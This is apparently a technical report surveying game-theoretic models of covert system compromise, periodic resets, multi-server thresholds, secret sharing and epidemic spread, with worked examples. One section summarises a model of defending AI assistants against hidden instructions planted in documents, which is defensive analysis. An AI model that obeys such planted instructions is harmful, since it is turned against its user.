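*Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) presents a model that takes into account that real break-ins take time and that some attackers don't care what a particular company does. A single targeted attacker, such as a spy, sees every reset immediately and chooses when to attack. Each attack takes a random amount of time and fails if the defender resets the system before it finishes. The defender cannot see any of the attacks.

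Many other attackers are non-targeted, such as criminals who infect whichever computers visit a booby-trapped web page. They choose methods that suit a huge pool of victims, so one company's reset schedule has almost no effect on what they do. Their successful attacks arrive at random at a fixed average rate, whatever the defender does.

Against a regular schedule, the targeted attacker should attack right after a reset or not at all, since waiting only shortens its time in control. It attacks if the expected control before the next reset is worth more than the attack costs. The defender's best response is always either a regular schedule or no resets. Laszka and colleagues point out that this contradicts the advice from FlipIt to use random resets against an attacker who can adapt. Random timing hides little from an attacker who sees every reset.

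If both sides choose without commitment, the model has four cases:

- Resets are too expensive to be worthwhile even under constant attack. The defender gives up, and the attacker ends up with permanent control.
- Resets are affordable but not frequent enough to deter. The attacker strikes after every reset, and control keeps changing hands.
- Non-targeted attacks alone make it worthwhile to reset so often that the targeted attacker stays away.
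- The defender would reset often enough to deter a targeted attacker that is active, but would slow down as soon as that attacker left. The paper finds no equilibrium here.

In the paper's main numerical example, an attack costs 1, and control is worth 1 per unit of time to the targeted attacker and 0.1 to the others. A targeted attack takes one time unit on average, and the other attacks arrive after one time unit on average. If the defender cannot commit to a strategy in advance, there is no equilibrium when a reset costs less than about 0.6. Both sides stay active when it costs between 0.6 and 1.09, and the defender gives up when it costs more. A defender who can commit deters the targeted attacker as long as a reset costs at most 1.93.

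With a reset cost of 0.8, the defender in equilibrium resets every 2.6 time units, and the targeted attacker has control 64% of the time. If the defender instead commits to resetting every 1.84 time units, the attacker stays out, and the defender's total loss falls by about half (own calculation). To deter an instant attacker, the defender would have to reset every time unit.

The fourth case seems to have no equilibrium because of a restriction on the attacker (own derivation). Suppose the defender resets just often enough to make the attacker indifferent. Without the restriction, the attacker can strike after a random share of the resets that is just large enough to keep the defender on schedule. With a reset cost of 0.4, the attacker strikes after 63% of the resets and has control about a third of the time. The periodic equilibrium of FlipIt works in the same way. So without commitment,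 a low reset cost probably leads to partial compromise, and an endless cycle of speeding up and slowing down is only one possibility.

Deterrence does not stop non-targeted attackers. In the example, they still control the resource 54% of the time after the targeted attacker has left (own calculation). The paper assumes a high rate of background attacks, but the problem remains at lower rates. If ordinary malware infects one of the company's servers every 100 days on average, and that server is reset every 15 days, it is infected about 7% of the time. More frequent resets reduce this share but cannot bring it to zero.

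### A race to find the flaw

So far the defender could only clean up after a takeover, or before one it didn't know about. It can also look for the flaw that a takeover would use and repair it first. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse this for AI systems, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses tools for its user. An attacker can redirect the assistant by hiding instructions in a document. Developers look for such flaws by running automated tests and by having people attack the system on purpose.

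If the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender may not need deterrence. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testing eventually removes every flaw if each remaining flaw has at least some fixed chance of being found in each round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none is left (own calculation from their bound). But if longer conversations keep making new attacks possible, there can always be some attack open, even though the defender eventually closes each one. The defender then has to make searching for open flaws unprofitable.

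The second half of the paper models that search as a race over one flaw. The defender first commits to a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ. The attacker sees both and chooses a search effort a. It pays cA per unit of effort in advance and finds the flaw at rate ra. (In this model r measures how productive the search is, and the attacker's reward per unit of time is v.) If the defender finds the flaw first, the race ends without harm. If the attacker finds it first, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. The attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m), so its expected profit is

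(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − cA·a.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (ra + m)² = θm/μ, where θ = vr/cA. Putting this back into the probability of winning gives

probability of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ) if mμ < θ,

and zero if mμ ≥ θ. The two rates multiply because the first bit of effort wins the race with a chance proportional to r/m, and a win is worth v/μ. Finding flaws faster lowers the attacker's chance, and repairing them faster lowers the prize.

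In the paper's baseline, m = μ = 1 and θ = 4, so the probability of compromise is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers it to 0.29. Doubling both raises their product to 4, and the attacker stops searching. If the defender can double only one, faster repair is better because it also halves the length of each compromise. It cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.5 to 0.15, while faster discovery cuts it to 0.29 (own calculation).

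A defence can be working even when attacks increase. With θ = 4 and μ = 1, raising m from 0.25 to 1 makes the attacker search harder to keep up in the race, but the probability of compromise still falls from 0.75 to 0.5 (own calculation).

Whether the defender should pay for full deterrence depends on the price w of raising m by one unit (κ in the paper) and the price η of raising μ by one unit. Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time under compromise. If the baseline rates don't already deter the attacker, deterrence is the best choice when w is at most L/(2θ) or η is low enough. With the paper's L = 8, this means w is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. If w is at least 2 and η is at least 6, the defender does best to buy nothing. At prices in between, it improves its defences but stops before the attacker gives up.

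When w = 1.5 and η = 2, doing nothing leaves the defender with expected losses of 4, while full deterrence costs 3.43. The defender does best by raising m slightly, to 1.09, and μ to 1.63, which leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise and brings total spending and losses to 3.03 (own calculation from the paper's rates). Close to the threshold, another unit of discovery prevents only about 1 unit of loss but costs 1.5, so the defender accepts the remaining risk.

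A lower repair cost η can also make compromises shorter without making them rarer. As long as the defender invests in both repair and search and the attacker stays active, a lower η leads the defender to repair faster and search less, while the product mμ stays the same. In one of the paper's examples with a low attack cost, being able to invest in repair leaves the probability of compromise at 0.58 but reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25.

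The model covers a single opportunity, so its probability of compromise is not ρ. If new flaws appeared every ten time units on average and the attacker treated each one separately, the baseline would give a ρ of about 0.05 (own calculation). Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative. Their simulations closely match the formulas, with a compromise probability of 0.498 in the baseline. But the simulations use the same assumed waiting times as the formulas, so the match confirms the algebra without showing whether real attackers search this way.

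### Why would the defender keep its commitment?

All these results assume that the defender sticks to its plan after the attacker has gone. At the ten-server company, resets every 15 days cost about $4,900 a year per server, and after a year without an intrusion, somebody will question that expense. Laszka and colleagues recommend that defenders publish their schedule, but a defender can publish a schedule for free and then abandon it, so the attacker needs some other reason to believe it.

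One possible reason is that ordinary malware alone makes frequent resets worthwhile, as in the third of the four cases above, so the company has no temptation to stop. If a malware infection costs the company $300 a day, the same as a targeted attack, one infection about every 160 days is enough for the company to want a reset every 15 days anyway. If an infection costs only $30 a day, no rate of infection is high enough (own calculation).

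Another possible reason is reputation. A company that slackens saves $13.33 a day per server until the attacker notices. It then falls back to the ordinary equilibrium, where it earns $11.67 a day less than under the commitment. If the attacker takes a year to notice, these losses cancel the savings after another 14 months (own calculation, leaving out the damage done before the company reacts). A company that looks more than about two years ahead therefore does better to keep resetting, while a manager who answers only for this year's budget does better to slacken.

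This argument works only if somebody checks what the defender does. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) sets out the usual reasoning, in which attackers watch a defender for a while and learn how often it takes each action. It also points out that a defender can't build a reputation for choosing one action over another if the two look the same from outside. For example, an outsider may be able to see that a server has restarted, but not whether the administrator reinstalled it or only rebooted it. The company could then become known for restarting its servers often, but not for reinstalling them often.

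Hidden resets can deter attacks at half the frequency that visible ones require, but they make the problem worse because an attacker can't see when they stop. The attacker could check by attacking occasionally. With resets every 15 days, a test attack costs it only $25 on average, so one test a year is cheap. But each test is also a real takeover that lasts about a week, so one a year raises ρ from zero to 0.02 (own calculation). An outside auditor would remove the need for tests by confirming the number of resets per quarter without giving the dates, provided attackers trusted the auditor.

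Defenders may also try to look more committed than they are. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes a multi-period homeland security model in which the defender chooses between short-term spending and long-term investment. In several cases, the defender gains by imitating another type of defender. If attacks are expensive and the attacker can't observe past defences, costly short-term spending can be enough to deter an attack.

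Folk theorems are general results in game theory about what patient players can sustain through rewards and punishments. In their basic form, the players repeat the same game and can see what the other did. If both care enough about the future, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure on its own. The company and the attacker can each secure only zero, the attacker by staying out and the company by giving up. Nearly every ρ between 0 and 1 would then be possible, with very few moves on either side (own derivation). So even where a folk theorem applies, it shows that a truce could last but doesn't predict the level of compromise.

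The conditions of folk theorems for repeated games also fit this contest badly, because it is a stochastic game. Folk theorems for stochastic games exist, but they need further conditions. A defender who resets without seeing attacks can't punish them. Also, if one attacker agrees to slow down, another may take its place. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its opponent's last move, may matter once players get feedback.

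Zero-determinant strategies, first found in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, might let a defender force a good outcome without the attacker's cooperation. A player using one chooses each move at random, with probabilities that depend on what both players did last time. With the right probabilities, the two players' average payoffs satisfy a fixed linear relation, whatever the opponent does. For example, the player might ensure that its own average is 10 minus twice the opponent's, or that the opponent's average is a fixed number.

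*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-determinant strategies to a defender who keeps moving its protection among several targets. Against an attacker who responds optimally, such a strategy never earns the defender more than the Stackelberg commitment, almost by definition. In some games it earns the same, and in the paper's simulations of networked devices the gap was small.

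The practical advantage of a zero-determinant strategy is that it is faster to compute. The time to find one grows with the cube of the number of targets, while the worst-case time for the exact Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially. The zero-determinant strategy was also steadier in some simulations where the opponent kept switching between honest and malicious behaviour.

These strategies don't solve the company's problem. The defender has to know which target the attacker chose last time, which rules out hidden takeovers. The attacker must also choose a target in every round and can't stay away, so the model can't describe deterrence in the sense used here. The defender's commitment is again an assumption, which Cheng and colleagues justify by noting that organisations rarely change a defensive strategy once it is in place.

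## Which parts stay clean when there are many to defend?

So far each server has been a separate contest, worth a fixed amount per day to whoever held it. In many systems, though, a server's value depends on who holds the others. If four web servers each hold a full copy of the customer database, an attacker who takes one of them has the whole database. If the company instead splits the key to the database over four servers, and all four pieces are needed to use it, three compromised servers are worth nothing to the attacker.

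### What counts as losing the system

Suppose that each of four servers is compromised a quarter of the time, independently of the others, so that ρ is 0.25. How often the attacker controls the system depends on how many servers it needs at once (own calculation, from the binomial distribution):

| Servers the attacker needs | Share of time the system is lost |
|---|---|
| all four | 0.4% |
| at least three | 5% |
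| at least two | 26% |
| at least one | 68% |

At least one server is clean 99.6% of the time, but that keeps the system safe only if the attacker needs every server. The company with the split key is therefore safe almost all the time, while the company with four copies of its database is exposed for two thirds of the year, because the attacker needs only one copy. Even with a split key, a defender who makes blind resets doesn't know which server is clean.

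The figures also depend on the servers being compromised and restored independently. If one flaw opened all four servers and the company always reinstalled them together, they would always be compromised at the same time, and every entry in the table would be 25%.

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath, Felegyhazi and Buttyán, 2014) extends FlipIt to several parts and studies two extreme rules for when the attacker controls the system. Under the AND rule, the attacker must hold every part, while under the OR rule one part is enough. If neither player learns anything during the game, the two rules are the same with the players' roles swapped, because an attacker who needs every part is in the same position as a defender who must keep every part clean.

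### Moving on all parts at once or one at a time

Each player can run a separate timetable for each part (independent moves) or act on all parts at the same moment (synchronised moves). Suppose moves come at completely random times, with each of n parts reset at rate α and taken over at rate β. Under the AND rule, the attacker controls the system for a share of time equal to

- (β/(α + β))ⁿ if both players move independently;
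- β/(β + nα) if the attacker takes all parts at once and the defender resets them independently;
- β/(α + β) if both synchronise.

In the second case, the attacker keeps control until any part is reset, and with n separate timetables the first reset comes n times as soon. The next table compares the combinations for four servers and equal rates. Its entries were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas.

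| Defender resets | Attacker takes | Lost under AND | Lost under OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time | one at a time | 6% | 94% |
| one at a time | all at once | 20% | 80% |
| all at once | one at a time | 20% | 80% |
| all at once | all at once | 50% | 50% |

In every row, each server is compromised half the time and both players make the same number of moves. The rows differ only in coordination, but the share of time the system is lost ranges from 6% to 94%.

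Under AND, the defender does better with independent resets whatever the attacker does, and the attacker does better by taking everything at once, which leads to 20%. Under OR, these preferences are reversed, which leads to 80%. *FlipThem* therefore advises companies to change cryptographic keys at different times if an attacker needs all of them, and at the same time if any one of them is enough. Synchronising is a disadvantage when costs differ a lot between parts, because a player who always moves on everything can't move more often on the parts with lower costs.

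The same distinction affects how often the company must reset its servers to deter an attack (own derivation). Suppose control of the four-server system is worth R = $200 a day to the attacker, four times the earlier figure for one server, and each takeover still costs $400. The attacker knows the reset rate but can't see the resets, which come every T days on each server. If the four timetables are independent and the attacker takes everything at once, it still holds a given server z days later with probability 1 − z/T, and all n of them with probability (1 − z/T)ⁿ. Adding this up over time gives T/(n + 1) days of control on average, for n takeovers. The attack loses money if

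R·T/(n + 1) < n·kA, that is, if T < n(n + 1)·kA/R.

Retaking the servers at different times doesn't help the attacker, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. With n = 4 and kA/R = 2 days, the company can wait up to 40 days between resets of a server.

| What the attacker needs | How the company resets | Longest interval that deters | Cost of resets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four servers | independently | 40 days | $20 |
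| all four servers | all at once | 16 days | $50 |
| any one server | either way | 4 days | $200 |

Splitting the key and staggering the resets costs a tenth as much as protecting four copies of the same secret. Deterrence would still be worthwhile for the company with four copies if the system is worth $1,200 a day to it.

Besides independent and synchronised timetables, *FlipThem* covers strategies in which a player decides whether to move based on how long ago it last moved on each part. For two parts, a linear program (a standard method for optimising under constraints) finds the attacker's best reply to a given defence. In one example under the AND rule, the defender resets both parts at random times, the second three times as often as the first, and the second is also cheaper to take. The attacker's best reply is a fixed cycle in which it takes the second part twice for each time it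 takes the first. If the defender makes the same number of resets at regular intervals, attacking becomes less profitable.

Laszka, Horvath and colleagues looked for an equilibrium by having the program improve each player's strategy in turn. In the vast majority of cases the strategies cycled, which they take as a sign that no equilibrium exists. This is weak evidence, because two players of rock-paper-scissors who take turns switching to the best reply will also cycle forever, although that game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random.

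### When the attacker needs some of the parts

Most real systems lie between the two extremes. A large website may keep working after losing some of its servers. Computers that must agree on a common record can do so only if fewer than a third of them send false information. *Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) analyses the general case, in which the attacker controls the system while holding at least t of its n parts.

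In the version they solve exactly, the defender resets the whole system in one move, such as reinstalling a cloud service from a clean image. The resets come at random times with rate μ. The attacker takes one further part at a time, also at random, with rate λ. At any moment, the next event is a takeover with probability λ/(λ + μ). The attacker has to win this race t times in a row, so it controls the system for a share of time equal to

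(λ/(λ + μ))ᵗ.

The total number of parts has dropped out. Only the threshold matters, along with whatever n adds to the cost of a full reset.

Let κ compare the cost of a full reset with the cost of taking one part, each relative to what control of the whole system is worth to that player. If both players choose their rates optimally, λ/μ = κ, and the system is lost for a share of time equal to

(κ/(1 + κ))ᵗ, provided that κ > t − 1.

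For t = 1, this is the result for random timing in the single-server game. With κ = 2, the system is lost 67% of the time if the attacker needs only one part and 44% if it needs two. If it needs three or more, the condition fails and the attacker prefers to stop, because it would pay for several parts before earning anything and lose money overall.

It follows that loss is never low in an equilibrium with an active attacker (own derivation). An attacker who needs several parts either succeeds often or doesn't find the attempt worthwhile. At the boundary κ = t − 1, the share is ((t − 1)/t)ᵗ, which is 25% for t = 2 and rises towards 37% for large t.

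When κ is below t − 1, Leslie and colleagues describe an equilibrium without attacks, in which the defender keeps resetting at a small minimum rate. This is an equilibrium only if that rate is high enough to deter the attacker, so the defender must again commit to it. A higher threshold makes that commitment cheaper. With R = $200 and kA = $400 as before, random full resets deter this attacker if they come every 2 days on average for t = 1, every 8 days for t = 2 and every 19 days for t = 4 (own calculation).

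These intervals are too long if the attacker can prepare several break-ins and launch them within the same hour, which the model rules out. Such an attacker could take the system in one sweep, at a cost of t·kA, and hold it until the next reset. To deter this attack, the company would have to reset every 4 days for t = 2 and every 8 days for t = 4.

If the threshold is a fixed share of the parts, adding parts raises t. Leslie and colleagues conclude that a large enough system keeps the attacker out if the cost of a full reset grows more slowly than the number of parts. They consider this plausible for a cloud service but doubt it for passwords, because the cost of making users choose new ones may grow faster than the number of users when there are thousands of them. A reset cost that grows in proportion to the number of parts also rules out an equilibrium with attacks if the cost per part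 is low enough. With a threshold of half the parts, for example, the reset cost per part must be less than half the takeover cost, both relative to the value of control (own derivation).

### When each part has its own cost

If the defender resets one randomly chosen part at a time, the number of compromised parts follows the binomial distribution used in the first table. When all parts have the same costs, the two players' optimality conditions again give λ/μ = κ, where κ now compares one reset with one takeover. Each part then has

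ρ = κ/(1 + κ),

whatever the threshold (own derivation). A κ of 1/3 gives the ρ of 0.25 assumed in that table. But an attacker who needs all four servers wouldn't stay in that game. Control for 0.4% of the time would earn it $0.78 a day, and the takeovers would cost $2.34.

*Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2017) allows each part i to have its own takeover cost aᵢ and reset cost dᵢ, both measured relative to the value of control. If the attacker needs every part, the candidate equilibrium leaves part i clean for a share aᵢ/(aᵢ + dᵢ) of the time. The attacker stays in the game only if these shares add up to less than one, which means that fewer than one part is clean on average.

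Suppose the key is split between two servers, one clean 20% of the time and the other 40%. These fractions add up to 0.6, so the attacker keeps attacking and controls the system for 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. If the company adds a third server that would be clean half the time, the sum rises to 1.1 and the attack is no longer worthwhile (own calculation). One well-protected part can therefore make the attacker give up on all of them.

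Under the AND rule, the defender can't do better by abandoning only some of the parts. Leslie and colleagues don't rule out that it could, but the defender's payoff is a concave function of its reset rates, so the point where small changes stop helping is also the best point overall (own derivation).

For thresholds between one and n, the range of κ in which both players want to stay can be narrow. With four equal parts and a threshold of two, it runs from about 0.48 to about 0.78 (own calculation). The attacker would rather drop out below that range, and the defender above it. In an example with three parts, a threshold of two and a κ of about 2, Leslie and colleagues simulated players who respond to each other's average past behaviour. The defender repeatedly abandoned the system, waited until the attacker had slowed down, and came back. In such cases the theory doesn't predict a stable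 share of compromise.

### Budgets decide which parts the defender gives up

So far, the defender could make as many resets as it was willing to pay for. A real security team has limited staff, and an hour spent on one server can't be spent on another. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff add such limits. The parts in their model are independent, and each has its own value r per unit of time, the same for both players. There is no threshold, so the attacker profits from every part it holds.

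The attacker sees each reset as it happens. An attack takes a fixed time w and costs CA, and a reset costs CD. The defender can make at most B resets per unit of time across all parts. The attacker can have at most M attacks in progress on average.

Suppose the defender resets a part at regular intervals, m times per unit of time. As in the earlier model of slow takeovers, the attacker should strike right after a reset or leave the part alone until the next one. If it strikes after a share p of the resets, the part stays clean for a time w after each of those resets and is compromised for the rest of the interval, so

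ρ = p(1 − mw).

Each player then spends its budget where the next unit gains the most. One more reset prevents a loss of r·w if the attacker strikes afterwards, so the defender's expected gain from it is p·r·w − CD. The attacker gains (r − m(rw + CA))/(mw) per unit of time spent attacking a part, and this gain falls as the defender resets the part more often.

In a Nash equilibrium, every part that the defender resets must offer the same gain per reset, or the defender would shift resets to the parts that offer more. A part that offers less gets no resets, even though the attacker always strikes it. The attacker takes it once and keeps it forever without having to attack again. Which parts the defender abandons depends on r·w − CD, not on value alone. Resetting a valuable server that an attacker can retake within minutes may be a worse use of the budget than resetting a less valuable one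 that takes weeks to break into.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists if attack times are fixed, but there can be several. In their example, two parts are each worth 1 per unit of time. Attacking part 1 takes 2 time units and costs 1, and resetting it costs 0.2. Attacking part 2 takes 1 time unit and costs 3.5, and resetting it costs 0.8. The defender can make at most one reset every 3 time units (B = 1/3), and M is 1/5.

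In one equilibrium, the defender resets each part every 6 time units, and the attacker strikes part 1 after 15% of its resets and part 2 after 90%. The defender gains 0.15 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.1 from another reset of part 1 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1 from another reset of part 2. The attacker earns 1.5 per unit of attack time on either part. Neither side therefore has a reason to shift effort between the parts.

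In another equilibrium, the defender uses its whole budget to reset part 1, so the attacker owns part 2 permanently. The attacker also attacks part 1 after 20% to 30% of that part's resets. Resetting part 2 would gain the defender 0.2 here, but resetting part 1 gains at least as much.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse the sequential game, in which the defender announces its reset rates first. The attacker then ranks the parts by their return per unit of attack time and works down the list until its budget runs out. The defender can therefore reset some parts just often enough to push them down the list, so that the attacker spends its budget elsewhere. The table adds the defender's best commitment for the example. The equilibrium rates are from the paper, and the other figures were calculated for this report.

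| | Equilibrium with both parts defended | Equilibrium with part 2 given up | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 reset every | 6 time units | 3 time units | 6 time units |
| Part 2 reset every | 6 time units | never | 6 time units |
| ρ of part 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.40 |
| ρ of part 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Defender's losses and spending | 1.02 | 1.13 to 1.17 | 0.57 |
| Attacker's net payoff | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

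The best commitment has the same reset rates as the equilibrium in which the defender protects both parts, but the attacker leaves part 2 alone and spends its whole budget on part 1. The attacker is indifferent between the two parts, so this outcome relies on the tie-breaking convention of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Changing the rates slightly, to 0.16 resets per time unit on part 1 and 0.17 on part 2, makes the attacker strictly prefer part 1 and removes the need for that convention. The defender's total rises only from 0.57 to 0.59. Like deterrence, this arrangement lasts only if the defender is committed to it.

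The defender's best commitment is hard to compute exactly when there are many parts, so the paper gives an algorithm that approximates it as closely as desired. In a numerical example with five parts worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the defender protects all of them while the attacker's budget is small, resetting the more valuable ones more often. As the budget grows, the defender abandons some of the low-value parts and concentrates on the rest. In one type of Nash equilibrium, a larger budget lowers the attacker's payoff, because the defender has resets to spare and uses more of them in response.

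An attacker who sees each reset gives up on a part if the defender resets it at least once every w + CA/r. For instant attacks, this is the 8 days from the previous section, so the ten-server company would need 1.25 resets a day to protect every server. If the administrator can manage only one a day, the company can keep eight servers clean and leave the other two permanently compromised (own calculation). The average ρ is then 0.2, but the company knows which servers are clean and can keep the payroll on one of them.

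The paper doesn't allow for a company that values its servers differently from the attacker. For such a company, the choice of those eight matters, because the number of resets needed to deter the attacker is proportional to the attacker's reward, while the benefit depends on the company's loss. The best candidates are servers whose compromise would hurt the company badly but earn the attacker little, such as a machine that holds backups (own derivation).

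In this model, each part's value doesn't depend on the others, so the model can't describe a split key, where holding three pieces out of four earns nothing. It also leaves out infections that spread from one part to another. FlipThem and its threshold versions cover the split key but, unlike this model, put no limit on either player's resources.

### The mobile adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied the same contest by assuming a limit on the attacker. In 1991, Ostrovsky and Yung introduced the *mobile adversary*, an attacker who moves from computer to computer and may eventually have visited every machine in a network, but can control only a limited number of them in any one period. The task is to design a protocol that stays secure for as long as this limit holds.

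Proactive secret sharing is the standard example. It builds on Shamir's 1979 method for splitting a secret. To split the number 7 so that any two of four servers can recover it, a dealer chooses a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each server one point on it. Servers 1 to 4 receive 10, 13, 16 and 19. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Real schemes use arithmetic modulo a prime so that a single point reveals nothing. If recovery should require t servers, a polynomial of degree t − 1 replaces the line.

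On its own, this doesn't stop a patient attacker, who can copy one share this year and another the next. So the servers refresh their shares at the start of each period. Together they add a random line that passes through zero at x = 0, for instance 5x. The new line is 7 + 8x, the new shares are 15, 23, 31 and 39, and the servers erase the old ones. The secret is still 7. An attacker who copied 10 from server 1 before the refresh and 23 from server 2 after it would draw a line through the two points and get −3 instead of 7. Each server contributes a random part of the added line, so no single server learns the whole line.

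A refresh makes stolen shares useless, but it doesn't remove an intruder, so the defender also has to clean the servers. Leslie and colleagues point out that their full reset is a common defence against mobile adversaries in protocols where several computers jointly compute on secret data.

The secret is guaranteed to stay safe if the attacker compromises fewer than t servers in each period, where a server compromised during a refresh counts for both periods. This is a stricter requirement than a low ρ, because an attacker can copy a share in a moment and the copy stays useful until the next refresh. In the equilibrium of the periodic game, the company resets each server every 16 days and the attacker takes each one every 192 days. ρ is only 0.04, but the attacker compromises a given server with probability 1/12 in any 16-day period. If the company refreshes the shares at every reset and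 the servers are compromised independently, an attacker who needs two of four shares has about a 58% chance of getting them within a year. The chance is about 5% if the attacker needs three shares and about 0.1% if it needs all four (own calculation).

An attacker who wants the secret wouldn't keep to that timetable, however. It would try to take t servers within the same period. If takeovers are instant, more frequent refreshes don't prevent this, since the attacker pays t·kA once and leaves with the secret. For a secret worth V to the attacker, costs deter it only if

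t·kA > V (own derivation).

If each takeover costs $400, a threshold of three protects a secret worth up to $1,200. Frequent refreshes help if takeovers take time. If the attacker needs a week for each server and can work on only one at a time, it can't collect three shares between refreshes two weeks apart.

The cryptographic proofs assume a limit on the number of compromised servers, but don't show that a real attacker will stay within it. The games are meant to derive such a limit from costs, but they do so only on average. In most of their equilibria, the attacker exceeds any threshold from time to time, which is tolerable for a website but would expose a secret. Both approaches also overestimate security if the servers run the same software, because one flaw may let an attacker take over all of them. The first takeover might then cost $400 and the others almost nothing, so a threshold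 of three wouldn't protect a secret worth much more than $400.

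## What changes when compromise spreads from one part to another?

In the models so far, the attacker pays for every server it takes. With a computer worm, the attacker has to pay only for the first machine, because each infected machine then tries to infect others. An intruder can also use passwords saved on one server to enter the next. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which people recover from a disease but can catch it again. For the company's servers, recovery is a reset, which cleans a machine without making it immune.

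### When does an infection die out?

Suppose each compromised server tries to infect another server b times a day on average, picking its target at random. Attempts on servers that are already compromised change nothing. The company resets each compromised server at rate g, the cure rate. (Blind resets of every server at random times have the same effect.) If a share ρ of the servers is compromised, new infections happen at rate bρ(1 − ρ) per server and cures at rate gρ. The two rates are equal if ρ = 0 or ρ = 1 − g/b. The second value is positive only if b is larger than g, and the infection then settles there. So in the long run

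ρ = 0 if b ≤ g,

ρ = 1 − g/b if b > g.

With b = 0.4 and g = 0.1, a compromised server makes four attempts in the ten days before its reset, and ρ is 0.75. If the company triples the cure rate to 0.3, ρ falls to 0.25. At a cure rate of 0.4, the infection dies out. In the two-state model, ρ = a/(a + d) stays above zero however fast the defender works, because clean servers are taken over at the fixed rate a. When compromise spreads between servers, a equals bρ, so takeovers become rarer as the number of compromised servers falls.

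The formula is a *mean-field approximation*, which replaces the random number of compromised servers with its average. In the exact model, that number can reach zero by chance, and the infection then never restarts. As *Epidemics on networks with heterogeneous population and stochastic infection rates* (2016) points out, every infection therefore dies out eventually, but above the threshold this can take a very long time.

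How long an infection lasts depends heavily on the number of servers (own calculation). With ten servers, b = 0.4 and g = 0.1, an infection that starts on one server lasts almost nine years on average. With g = 0.3, it lasts 11 days on average, or 26 days if it starts on all ten, so the predicted infection level of 25% applies for at most a few weeks. With a thousand servers and the same rates, an infection that took hold would not end within the company's lifetime.

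### Why well-connected servers matter

Real servers don't all exchange data with each other. In the network version, a compromised server infects each clean server it is linked to at rate β per link. The mean-field approximation now gives each server its own probability of compromise, and treats the states of neighbouring servers as independent. The infection dies out if

g ≥ β·λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked servers and a 0 for each pair without a link. Roughly, λ₁ measures how fast the number of possible infection routes grows with each extra step.

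A star network shows why well-connected servers raise λ₁. Suppose one central server is linked to nine others, which are not linked to each other. Before its reset, a compromised centre infects up to 9β/g outer servers on average, and each of those reinfects the centre β/g times. One infection of the centre therefore leads to up to 9β²/g² reinfections of it. That number is above one if β/g is above 1/3, which matches the star's eigenvalue of 3 (own derivation). The outer servers could not sustain an infection without the centre, which keeps reinfecting them.

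Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem (2009), in *Protecting Against Network Infections*, compare a star with a line, where each server has links only to the next and the previous one. They also prove that the sum of all cure rates needed to reach the threshold is smallest when each server's cure rate is proportional to its number of links. The table applies their results to ten servers with β = 0.1 per day (own calculation).

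| Network | Links | λ₁ | Cure rate needed if equal for all | Sum of cure rates if equal | Sum if proportional to links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Star | 9 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| All linked to each other | 45 | 9 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The star and the line have the same number of links, but if the company resets every server equally often, the star needs over 50% more resets than the line to clean. If the company instead resets the centre 0.9 times a day and each outer server 0.1 times a day, the star needs no more resets than the line.

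The mean-field approximation never underestimates a server's exact probability of compromise, according to a proof cited in *Optimal Vaccine Allocation to Control Epidemic Outbreaks in Arbitrary Networks* (2013), so it is safe for a defender to use. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) adds that 1/λ₁ is only a lower bound on the exact threshold for β/g, so a cure rate above β·λ₁ is enough, though a lower one might do. The bound is very close to the exact threshold if all servers are linked to each other, but less so for a star. The same paper also notes that the threshold is above zero in any finite network, correcting a widely cited belief that it is zero in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have a huge number of links.

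### Why separate owners do too little

On the internet, no single defender sets all the cure rates. In Omic and colleagues' game, each server has its own owner, who chooses its cure rate and pays for it whether or not the server is compromised, as with blind resets. The owner minimises this expense plus the loss from compromise. Let p be the price of protection relative to that loss. In the terms used here, p = β·kD/c, the reset's break-even time multiplied by the infection rate per link (own derivation). The paper's main results are:

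- If p is at least 1 for every owner, nobody resets anything and every server is permanently compromised.
- An owner whose server has n links always resets it at some positive rate if p is below 1/n.
- No equilibrium lies strictly below the threshold for spread, because an owner could then save money by resetting slightly less often without any risk of infection.

Suppose two departments own one server each, and a compromised server infects the other once a day on average. A reset costs $240 and a day of compromise $300, so p is 0.8. In equilibrium, each department resets its server every four days and has it compromised 75% of the time, which costs it $285 a day in total. If both reset daily, the infection would die out and each would pay only $240 (own calculation from the paper's formulas). At the equilibrium, one more reset saves its owner $240, exactly what it costs. It also saves the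 other department $60, which the owner ignores. (For two servers the mean-field percentages are far too high, since the exact infection would die out after about two weeks, but the incentive is the same.)

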